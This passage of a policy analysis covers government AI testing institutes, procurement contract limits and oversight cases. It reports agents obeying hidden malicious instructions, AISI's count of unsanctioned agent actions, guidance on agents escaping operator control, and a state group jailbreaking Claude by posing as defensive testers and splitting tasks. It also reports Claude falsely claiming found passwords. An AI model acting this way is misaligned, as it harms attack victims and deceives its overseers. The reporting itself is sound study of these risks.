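The clearest benefit so far is that developers have fixed flaws. In July 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. UK AISI tested the same product's safeguards and reported more than a dozen weaknesses.

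The two institutes have also published joint evaluations. In 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results about four weeks after the model's release. They published their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 that December. These reports gave the public more information than the companies' own claims could, but the Claude results came too late for people deciding whether to use the model when it was released.

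In August 2026, UK AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet across 122 runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. At most 16% of the runs can therefore have involved such an action. This rate would not carry over to ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards differ, but the finding matters to any ministry that plans to let an agent act for it.

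CAISI has published most freely about foreign competitors. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The finding was useful to buyers, but Lutnick also used it to promote American AI. Readers would trust it more easily if CAISI still published equally blunt reports about American models.

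CAISSI has released some of its recent work through a partner, the American company Scale AI. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes, and tested about 30 frontier models on it. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale also does AI work for the Pentagon, and Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. A test that a supplier helped to write can still be good, but someone without a stake in the results should check it.

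Neither institute seems to have published an evaluation of a system that its own country's police, immigration officers or armed forces use. Their work on general-purpose models covers some of the same products, and a test of a model's hacking skills is relevant no matter who uses the model. But such tests won't show whether a police force wrongly flags people, or whether an analyst accepts every name on a model's list. Somebody would have to test the system as the agency uses it, with the agency's data and staff.

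### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

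The companies committed to introduce controls to monitor what their models can do, create internal teams to do this, work with independent outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

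The accord had no published timetable until officials met the companies on 3 December and announced one. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets it out.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
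| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord easier to check, since a company either has an auditor by New Year or does not. But each company hires its own auditor, and the administration had not said by November how it would monitor the companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring cases against companies for deceiving consumers, and might conceivably do so against one that publicly promised an audit and skipped it. That would enforce the safety promise only indirectly, and only if the FTC chose to act.

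All four commitments concern the companies' conduct, so a company could keep them all while a government customer used its models to monitor protesters. Four of the signatories also received the 2025 Pentagon contracts, so the administration is asking its own suppliers to regulate themselves.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy, five days after the accord. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff and has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, its recommendation is due at the start of February 2027. The task force will also review how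 companies and agencies report breaches and other incidents.

The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who made the Pentagon's case against Anthropic's restrictions. The Pentagon's main AI office has answered to Michael since August 2025, and its head describes its mission as "decisive military superiority", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Michael therefore helps lead the body that assesses AI's risks while overseeing one of the government's largest users of AI. Clayton has a similar conflict because he coordinates the intelligence agencies.

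Their positions have advantages. Clayton can obtain classified evidence that a civilian regulator might never see. He also used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions during his tenure, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The Force could use its report to examine how agencies use AI. But Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the appointments treat model safety as a national security matter, suited to secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of privacy and civil rights.

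### How the NSA used a standards body

NIST has had trouble before when a security agency helped with technical work that the public relies on. In 2006 it published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make secret encryption keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American government systems, had supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

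The method uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve on which a point can be added to itself repeatedly to reach another point. The generator holds a secret number, s. It calculates s × Q to produce its output and s × P to produce its next secret. Working backwards from s × Q to s would take far too long to be practical. But suppose that the person who chose the points knows a number e such that P = e × Q. Then

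e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P

Anyone who knows e can turn an output into the generator's next secret and predict every number that follows. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. They did not claim that the NSA had kept such a number, and nobody has publicly proved it since. NIST left the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of one. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA, a security company, $10 million to make the method the default in a widely used product. RSA denied knowingly weakening its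 products.

The payment is the closest parallel to AI procurement, because a security agency apparently used a purchase to spread a technology that another part of the government had endorsed. The technology also put others at risk. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which used the same method with its own version of Q, discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with another, which could have let them read customers' encrypted traffic.

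NIST removed the method from its standard and asked a panel of outside experts what had gone wrong. In 2014 the panel told NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own and to be ready to reject the NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST published rules for developing cryptographic standards, with public comment and more openness about who contributed. It still consults the NSA, as the law requires.

Interference with an institute's tests of a frontier model would be harder to detect than the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG was. Outside cryptographers could find that flaw because the design was published, but outsiders usually can't see a frontier model, the full test or the complete results. Even after the cryptographers had explained the problem, NIST took six years to act.

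CAISI now also works with the NSA. In October 2026 they and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents where AI agents escape their operators' control during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI drew on its own experience of secure testing. Much of the advice is sensible, such as giving agents as little access as possible and checking the shutdown mechanism before restarting them. But the agencies also ask developers to share details of incidents and near-misses with both CAISI and an NSA centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

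The NSA has expertise that CAISI lacks, and it can warn the operators of threatened systems. But it attacks networks as well as defending them, so before reporting an incident for safety reasons, a developer should ask in writing whether the NSA may use the details for anything else.

### A checklist of separation

Separation requires that the offices that buy and use AI have no control over the testers or their findings. Complete separation would be a mistake, because testers need classified knowledge to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and a ministry should read the safety tests before it buys a model. The table applies five checks to the two institutes as they stood in early December 2026.

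| What to check | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| **Budget:** can it plan without relying on a buyer's goodwill? | Partly. It gets about $80 million a year through the science department. | No. It gets $10 million a year and has no permanent funding in statute. |
| **Appointment:** does the law protect its head from dismissal over a finding? | No. | No. It has had no permanent director since July. |
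| **Publication:** can it publish without a minister's consent, apart from dangerous details? | It has no legal right but publishes often. | It has no legal right and has stopped publishing its model reports. |
| **Scope:** must it test the state's own uses of AI? | No. | No. |
| **Distance from buyers:** do different people run testing and procurement? | Partly. Its department also promotes AI in public services. | Partly. The Commerce Department does not buy for the Pentagon, but the White House directs both. |

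UK AISI does better, mostly because it has more money and still publishes. Both depend on ministers' goodwill, which a new minister could withdraw as easily as Kyle changed the remit. OpenAI's proposal to put CAISI into statute would help with the centre's budget. OpenAI also suggests that the director report to a cabinet member, which would give the centre more influence but wouldn't protect the director from dismissal.

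Publication probably deserves the most weight, because outsiders can see whether reports appear and use them to help judge whether someone is interfering with the other checks. Scope is the most neglected check, since neither government requires its institute to examine the state's own systems. A legislature could change that by letting the institute test police, welfare and immigration systems and send any classified findings to a committee with security clearance.

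Procurement rules can support safety testing if agencies must wait for it to finish before they buy. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, and wants each system tested as agencies will use it. Such a rule would give the institute influence over the government's use of AI without a veto over public releases. It would also put pressure on the institute to approve whatever an agency urgently wanted, so the institute would need the protections in the table first.

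Even without a statute, a developer can sign its testing agreement with the government separately from any supply contract, so that losing one does not end the other. It can also ask for a list of the agencies that will receive the results, a ban on using the results in price negotiations or for offensive operations, and the right to publish its own summary. A testing institute may have to refuse some of these terms, particularly where other laws require it to share information, but the developer would then know before handing over a model who else was likely to see the results.

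## Writing limits into a government contract

Developers publish usage policies for all their customers, but a government supply contract can override those policies. A supplier that wants a restriction to bind an agency therefore has to get it into the contract.

Restrictions differ in what they forbid beyond the law, who interprets them and whether they still apply if the law changes. A supplier has five main options and can combine some of them.

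| Option | What it forbids beyond the law | Who interprets it first | If the law becomes looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-lawful-use term | Nothing | The agency's lawyers | The agency gains the new freedom at once |
| Named prohibition | The uses it names | Both sides, who may disagree | The prohibition stays |
| Prohibition tied to existing law | Little or nothing at signing | Mostly the agency's lawyers | It loosens too, unless the contract fixes the law as of a certain date |
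| Technical limit | Whatever the system can't do or reach | Whoever controls the settings | It stays until someone changes the system |
| No sale | Every use of that supplier's model | The supplier | Nothing changes |

A court may correct an interpretation of the contract, but only after someone has acted on it. Federal procurement rules generally require a supplier of commercial products to keep working while a dispute is pending, so a company that suspects a breach can't simply switch the model off. The Pentagon has also bought AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside most of those rules and let the parties write their own terms. In negotiating one, a supplier can ask for a right to suspend service, and the agency can ask for enough notice to find a replacement. The government can usually end either kind of deal when it likes, so an agency can escape a limit by ending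 the deal if it wants the forbidden use more than the product.

Technical limits avoid arguments over what a word in the contract means. A developer can run the model only on servers it manages, or add filters that block certain requests. But these limits are crude. A filter that blocks phone tracking would also block a search for a missing pilot, and a model confined to a data centre can still send a list of targets to drones elsewhere.

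A supplier that refuses to sell also gives up harmless work, such as translation and repair planning, and any influence over how the agency uses AI. Refusal makes most sense when the supplier expects the agency to ignore any limits it agrees to.

### The Pentagon's any-lawful-use policy

In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into the Pentagon's contracts for AI services within 180 days, by early July.

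A single standard has practical advantages. If each company set its own bans, an officer using models from several companies would have to know which model was answering to tell whether a request was allowed. A company could also change the military's rules mid-contract by updating its usage policy.

The standard has the same gaps as the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) made this point in a letter to Hegseth, citing autonomous weapons and the Pentagon's acquisition of commercial data about Americans. Because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives, a supplier that accepts the term also relies on rules its customer partly controls.

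### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Amodei described Anthropic's two limits in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons, but ruled out mass surveillance inside the United States and fully autonomous weapons. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make models more reliable, so that the weapons limit might one day become unnecessary.

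Both are named prohibitions, so they forbid things the law may allow and would still apply if the law changed. Their weakness is that they are vague. An administration official complained to Axios that the two categories had a large grey area. The objection is fair for the word "mass", which could mean a whole city or the few hundred people who attended one meeting.

The final disagreement was apparently over a single phrase. In a memo to staff that The Information published in March, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is only Anthropic's account of the failed talks. The Pentagon said publicly that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that it had no interest in conducting it. Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon's lawyers don't regard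 analysing purchased data as surveillance.

### OpenAI's published wording

Hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed, OpenAI announced its own agreement, and on 28 February it published some of the wording. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, with limits that mostly referred to existing law.

The contract barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon's weapons directive does not require manual control, so this limit ruled out little that the directive allowed. For surveillance, the contract listed the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, and several intelligence laws and rules. It barred "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, consistent with those laws and rules. An agency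 that had already concluded it could lawfully buy location data could read that clause as permission to analyse the data.

OpenAI argued that the contract referred to these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the weapons directive dated January 2023, but the ban applies where policy "requires" human control, which could mean the policy in force on the day of use. This matters because Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive in June.

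Critics attacked the surveillance wording in particular. On 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments and conceded that the company had rushed the deal. The new text barred intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including deliberately tracking or monitoring them with personal data bought from commercial sources. Altman also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a further change to the contract.

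The amendment goes well beyond the original and beyond what the law clearly requires. It still leaves the agency some discretion, because the ban begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws" and covers only intentional surveillance. An office might argue that it was studying patterns of movement and that any information about individual Americans was incidental.

OpenAI relied on technical limits too. It said it would supply the model only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve employees with security clearances. It argued that cloud-only supply would keep the model out of fully autonomous weapons, which would need to run it on board. This argument is plausible for a drone that loses its radio link, but less so for one that stays connected.

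If Amodei's account is right, the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI to a limit on purchased data within days of refusing one to Anthropic. It may have found the qualifications in OpenAI's limit easier to accept, or the dispute with Anthropic may have become too personal to settle. Warren asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had offered any other company terms it had not offered Anthropic in February.

### Google and the May agreements

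The public knows Google's terms mainly from press reports. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The reported contract said the system was "not intended for, and should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and required the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

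If the report is accurate, Google's limits are weaker than OpenAI's amended ones. "Should not" reads more like a shared expectation than a duty, and a court might not enforce it. A filter is also a poor safeguard if the customer can have it adjusted. The government did agree that these uses were outside the purpose of the deal, which could embarrass an official later found to have approved one.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. It described the permitted uses as "lawful operational use". Warren complained in her letter of 6 July that the Pentagon had released no other details of the contracts. It had instead cited the use of AI by more than 1.3 million of its staff in five months as evidence of success.

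Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements, including changes proposed during negotiations, and for an explanation of any differences between companies. She asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed since 28 February and what safeguards each company had obtained on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She also asked whether the Pentagon buys location data in bulk, whether it uses or plans to use AI to analyse such data, and whether the agreements allow surveillance that isn't aimed at anyone in particular. She set a deadline of 20 July and asked for unclassified answers where possible.

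Warren's request is reasonable, even though she opposes the administration on much of this and calls its war in Iran illegal in the same letter. The Pentagon has good reason to hide which networks a model runs on and what it does there, but an enemy would learn very little from a sentence forbidding the surveillance of Americans. OpenAI published its wording without any obvious damage to security.

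Secrecy also weakens the suppliers' bargaining position. According to press reports that Warren cites, officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. A company that can't see its competitors' contracts may believe they all accepted all the government's terms, even if one of them negotiated a limit that the company could have copied.

### The General Services Administration's clause

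The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government use to buy goods and services, so its standard terms can affect many more offices than one Pentagon deal does.

In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It would require a contractor to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would override any conflicting policy or commercial terms, including those of a developer that had not signed the contract. It would also ban the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

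The draft did not require a developer to retrain its model or alter its weights. A supplier would presumably have had to remove any filter or instruction that enforced its usage policy, but could have kept refusals that the model learned in training. The parties could also agree to revise the licence paragraph for a particular order. The any-lawful-use term was therefore a default, though a small supplier would have struggled to change it.

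After complaints from industry, GSA published a new draft on 17 June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the new licence, which was still irrevocable but "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), another law firm's analysis, confirms that the draft also dropped the ban on policy-based refusals. PSC (2026), a trade association of federal contractors, welcomed the narrower licence.

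The June draft was worse for suppliers in one respect, because the parties could no longer revise the clause between themselves for a particular order. Any adjustment needed written authorisation from the government's contracting officer. The clause still took precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies, as shown by the wording quoted in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

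| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The work defined in the contract or order |
| Can the supplier revoke the licence? | No | No |
| Refusals based on supplier policy | Banned | No ban |
| Conflict with the supplier's own terms | The clause prevails | The clause prevails |
| Changes for a single order | If both parties agree | Only with the contracting officer's written authorisation |

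Under the June wording, the description of the work becomes the main limit. An order for "translation of visa applications" would not cover tracking protesters, but an order for "analytical support to the agency's mission" might cover almost anything lawful. A supplier worried about misuse would have had to read each order closely and object to any vague one before accepting it.

GSA issued a final contract clause on large language models on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), and it took effect on 19 October. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause applies to new GSA solicitations, that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, and that a formal rulemaking with public comment will follow. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and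 handles government data directly.

GSA changed several provisions between the June draft and the final clause, so a supplier should check the licence paragraph in the final version. The government gained a broader power to suspend use of a model. The June draft allowed suspension until the supplier had fixed performance problems, but the final clause allows it "at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Another change helps suppliers, who now have to make only "reasonable efforts" to keep a model accurate and objective, rather than ensure that it follows a set of "unbiased AI principles" as the June draft required.

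The clause also reveals a problem that the Pentagon's direct deals with developers mostly avoid. The Coalition, which represents companies that sell to the government, says most contractors don't own the model they supply. They build a product on someone else's model or use one to do their work. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors may be responsible for meeting the final clause's requirements even when they don't control the model. A developer may firmly prohibit a use in its terms with a reseller, while the reseller has promised the agency broader use. Jenner & Block note that some developers may not even know that their model supports a federal contract. A developer that cares about a limit should require its resellers to repeat it in their government contracts and to turn down orders that conflict with it.

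### One request under each set of terms

Suppose a Pentagon office has bought six months of location records from the phones of 500,000 people in an American city. It asks a model to work out where each person lives, works and worships, and to group people who often meet. The office has no court order, and its lawyers have concluded, as the Defense Intelligence Agency did in 2021, that it doesn't need one to use data it bought. The table assumes that their view stands and that the office could buy access to the model under each set of terms.

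| Terms | Basis for the comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any lawful use | Pentagon policy | Allowed |
| Anthropic's prohibition | Public statement | Forbidden |
| OpenAI, 28 February | Published excerpt | Unclear, probably allowed |
| OpenAI, 2 March | Published amendment | Forbidden if the tracking is deliberate |
| Google | Press report | Unclear |
| The eight May agreements | Pentagon announcement | Allowed, unless an unpublished limit forbids it |
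| GSA, March draft | Full text | Allowed |
| GSA, June draft | Quoted extracts | Depends on the order |

Anthropic's prohibition most clearly rules out the request, because half a million people is "mass" on any reading. OpenAI's amended wording probably forbids it too, because grouping people by whom they meet is hard to describe as accidental and the text mentions purchased data. If the office belongs to an intelligence agency, the exclusion of those agencies would also block the request. The request goes against Google's reported wording, but the company could not veto it if the Pentagon insisted that it was a lawful operational decision.

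Small changes to the request make several of these answers less certain. Suppose the office asks only which phones have been near both a naval base and a foreign embassy. The model would still search everyone's records, but it might list only 12 people, and the office would call the work counterintelligence. Amodei's statement supported lawful counterintelligence, so Anthropic and the Pentagon could each claim that the agreed terms supported its position. Under OpenAI's amendment, the dispute would be over whether the office had deliberately monitored the other 499,988 people.

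A limit that protects only "U.S. persons" would generally leave out foreign students, tourists and people in the country illegally. In intelligence law, the term includes citizens and permanent residents. The purchased records would cover people in all these groups, and a phone's location history doesn't show its owner's immigration status. A limit that protects everyone located in the United States is easier to apply and covers more of the people at risk.

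Better drafting could settle most of these arguments before anybody signs. A contract could forbid the customer from using the model on location, browsing or communications records about more than 100 people in the United States in any 30 days, unless a court order covers them. It would have to specify that the ban applies however the customer obtained the records, and that people count toward the limit if their records are searched, even if they don't appear in the results. Without the 30-day period, an office could split 500,000 people into 5,000 batches of 100 and finish within days. The limit also has to apply to the customer as a whole, or 50 offices could each claim a separate allowance.

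The number 100 is arbitrary, and any number would sometimes block useful work. The parties could exempt searches for missing people and studies that remove identities before the model receives the data, although detailed location histories are hard to make anonymous. The weapons limit could also have an exception for defending a base against incoming drones, which would cover Michael's example without allowing a model to hunt for people in a city.

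The contract should also cover changes in the law and disputes. The simplest rule for legal changes is that a stricter law applies immediately, while a looser one changes the contract only once both sides agree in writing. The parties could appoint an arbitrator with a security clearance, who would have to settle disputes within three days. In an emergency, the military could act first and have the arbitrator review the decision afterwards, much as European police can start using live facial recognition before a judge has approved it. The Pentagon might still object to an outsider reviewing its operations, but it would have agreed to the rules in advance, and the supplier would have no power to stop an operation halfway through.

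## Finding out whether a government keeps to the limits

An arbitrator can't rule on a breach that nobody has noticed. The supplier often doesn't know what the agency does with a model, and how much the supplier can find out depends largely on where the model runs.

### What a supplier can see

A developer that runs a model on its own cloud handles every request and answer. It normally scans them with software, and its staff read only a small part of what the software flags. Some contracts rule out even this, because business and government customers often want a promise that nobody will keep or read their data. The developer then sees little more than who has an account and how heavily they use it.

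Many agencies buy access to AI models through a reseller rather than from the developer. The reseller may be a large cloud company or a software firm such as Palantir, which builds other companies' models into its defence products. Amazon tells customers of its Bedrock service that it doesn't share their requests with the models' developers. A developer in this position has to rely on the reseller to notice misuse, and the reseller has its own contract with the agency to protect.

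A classified network has no connection to the public internet, and the agency or a contractor with security clearance controls the records. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, told a court in March 2026 that the company could not see what military users typed into Claude or switch the model off during an operation. He was responding to the Pentagon's fear of sabotage, but the same facts mean that Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon respected the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

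Some customers hold the model's weights and run it on their own machines. The developer sees nothing after delivery, and the customer can retrain the model to stop it refusing requests.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | Can it check a ban on mass surveillance? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own cloud | Requests and answers, if the contract allows | Often |
| Reseller's cloud | Whatever the reseller passes on | Only with the reseller's help |
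| Classified network | Little or nothing, unless the agency shares its records | Only with the agency's help |
| Customer's own machines | Nothing | Only with the agency's help |

A rule that a person must review each target is harder to check in all four settings. The developer sees the same list of targets whether an officer spent ten minutes on each name or two seconds. Only the agency's own records of the operation could show the difference.

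No one can read all the records. Pentagon staff sent AI tools tens of millions of requests in five months, according to department figures that Warren cites. Suppose the total was 20 million and an inspector with clearance read 3,000 at random. If one request in 1,000 broke the limit, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^3,000). If only one in 100,000 did, the chance would be about 3%, even though staff would have made 200 forbidden requests. The inspector would do better to concentrate on the offices that buy personal data or choose targets.

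### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In May 2025, after protests by its employees and press reports about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) published a review of its work for Israel's defence ministry. The company had read documents and interviewed dozens of employees, with help from an outside firm. It found no evidence that anyone had used its AI or its cloud service, Azure, to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

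New reporting undermined the finding less than three months later. In August, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day in a separate area of Azure. The unit's commander had won support for the plan from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was collecting civilians' calls.

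Three sources from the unit said the military had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and justify arrests, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* by IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights. IHRB adds that Microsoft engineers in Israel, including former members of the unit, had built the separate area to the unit's specifications. Microsoft's headquarters did not know everything the engineers were doing.

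Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Neither Microsoft nor the firm opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They examined financial statements, internal documents and staff messages instead. On 25 September the company's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that these records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

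Microsoft could still have asked questions earlier. The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's Dutch servers, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. A supplier can see storage on that scale in its own bills. The bills don't show whether the data is phone calls or satellite pictures, but the supplier can ask the customer.

Microsoft disabled specified cloud storage and AI services for one unit of the ministry. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel and kept selling the ministry software, professional services, and other cloud and AI services, including translation. The cybersecurity work is easy to defend because it also protects ordinary people, but translation is harder to defend because the Associated Press had reported in February 2025 that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted messages. Human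 Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes a joint call by rights groups for Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies.

Microsoft may not have stopped the surveillance by cutting off the services. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian's questions about this.

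Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reports that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli office, left in May 2026 after the investigation, and that the company put the office under its French managers. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, added no factual findings but promised closer checks before national-security contracts and further checks when circumstances change. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* notes that the summary does not mention the departures in Israel. The public still knows the contents of the recordings only from journalists and their sources.

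### Claude in Caracas and Iran

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Anthropic's model Claude, which the Pentagon had access to through Palantir. Axios' sources said the forces had used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it, but Axios could not establish what Claude had done. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had been used, but said that every use had to follow its policies.

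Accounts differ on how Anthropic learned of it. A senior official told Axios that the company had asked whether its software was involved, and that the question had caused concern in the Pentagon. Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon and had held only routine technical conversations with partners. An unnamed source told Fox News that the company could see classified use and was confident that this use complied with the rules. The source's account is hard to reconcile with Ramasamy's statement to the court, unless the source meant reports from partners. Ramasamy's statement deserves more weight because he made it under oath and under his own name.

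If the official's account is right, Anthropic had to ask whether the customer was using its product in combat, and the customer took the question as a sign of disloyalty. A contract that required regular reports on use would have made the question routine.

The war with Iran began on 28 February, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had six months to phase them out. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. In March the Washington Post reported that Claude was being used in Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

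Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift large amounts of data, but he did not name Claude. He said people made the final decisions about what to strike. These reports describe no clear breach of Anthropic's limits, which allowed foreign intelligence work and partly autonomous weapons. It is still unclear how carefully officers checked the AI's suggestions.

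The question became urgent after a suspected American strike on a girls' school in Iran killed more than 100 children in February. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's office says she demanded an investigation, including into whether AI had helped select the target. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry blamed outdated information about the site. That does not rule out a role for AI, since software can also pass on outdated information. In July, Warren asked the Pentagon whether it used AI at any stage of choosing targets and how it checked the accuracy of the results, questions that a developer outside the classified network cannot answer.

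### Foreign governments on ordinary accounts

Developers have published far more about foreign governments, whose hackers and officials often use ordinary public accounts. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft said they had shut down accounts belonging to five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Most had used the models for routine tasks, such as translating text and fixing code.

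Later reports described uses closer to repression. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. OpenAI did not establish that anyone had built the system.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the most serious case. That September, the company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool, and spent ten days tracing it. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them.

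The attackers told Claude it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched the networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the victims and the authorities.

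Outsiders could not check much of this. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that would let other defenders look for the same attackers. China denied involvement. But the case shows how much a developer can reconstruct when it holds the records and is willing to read them.

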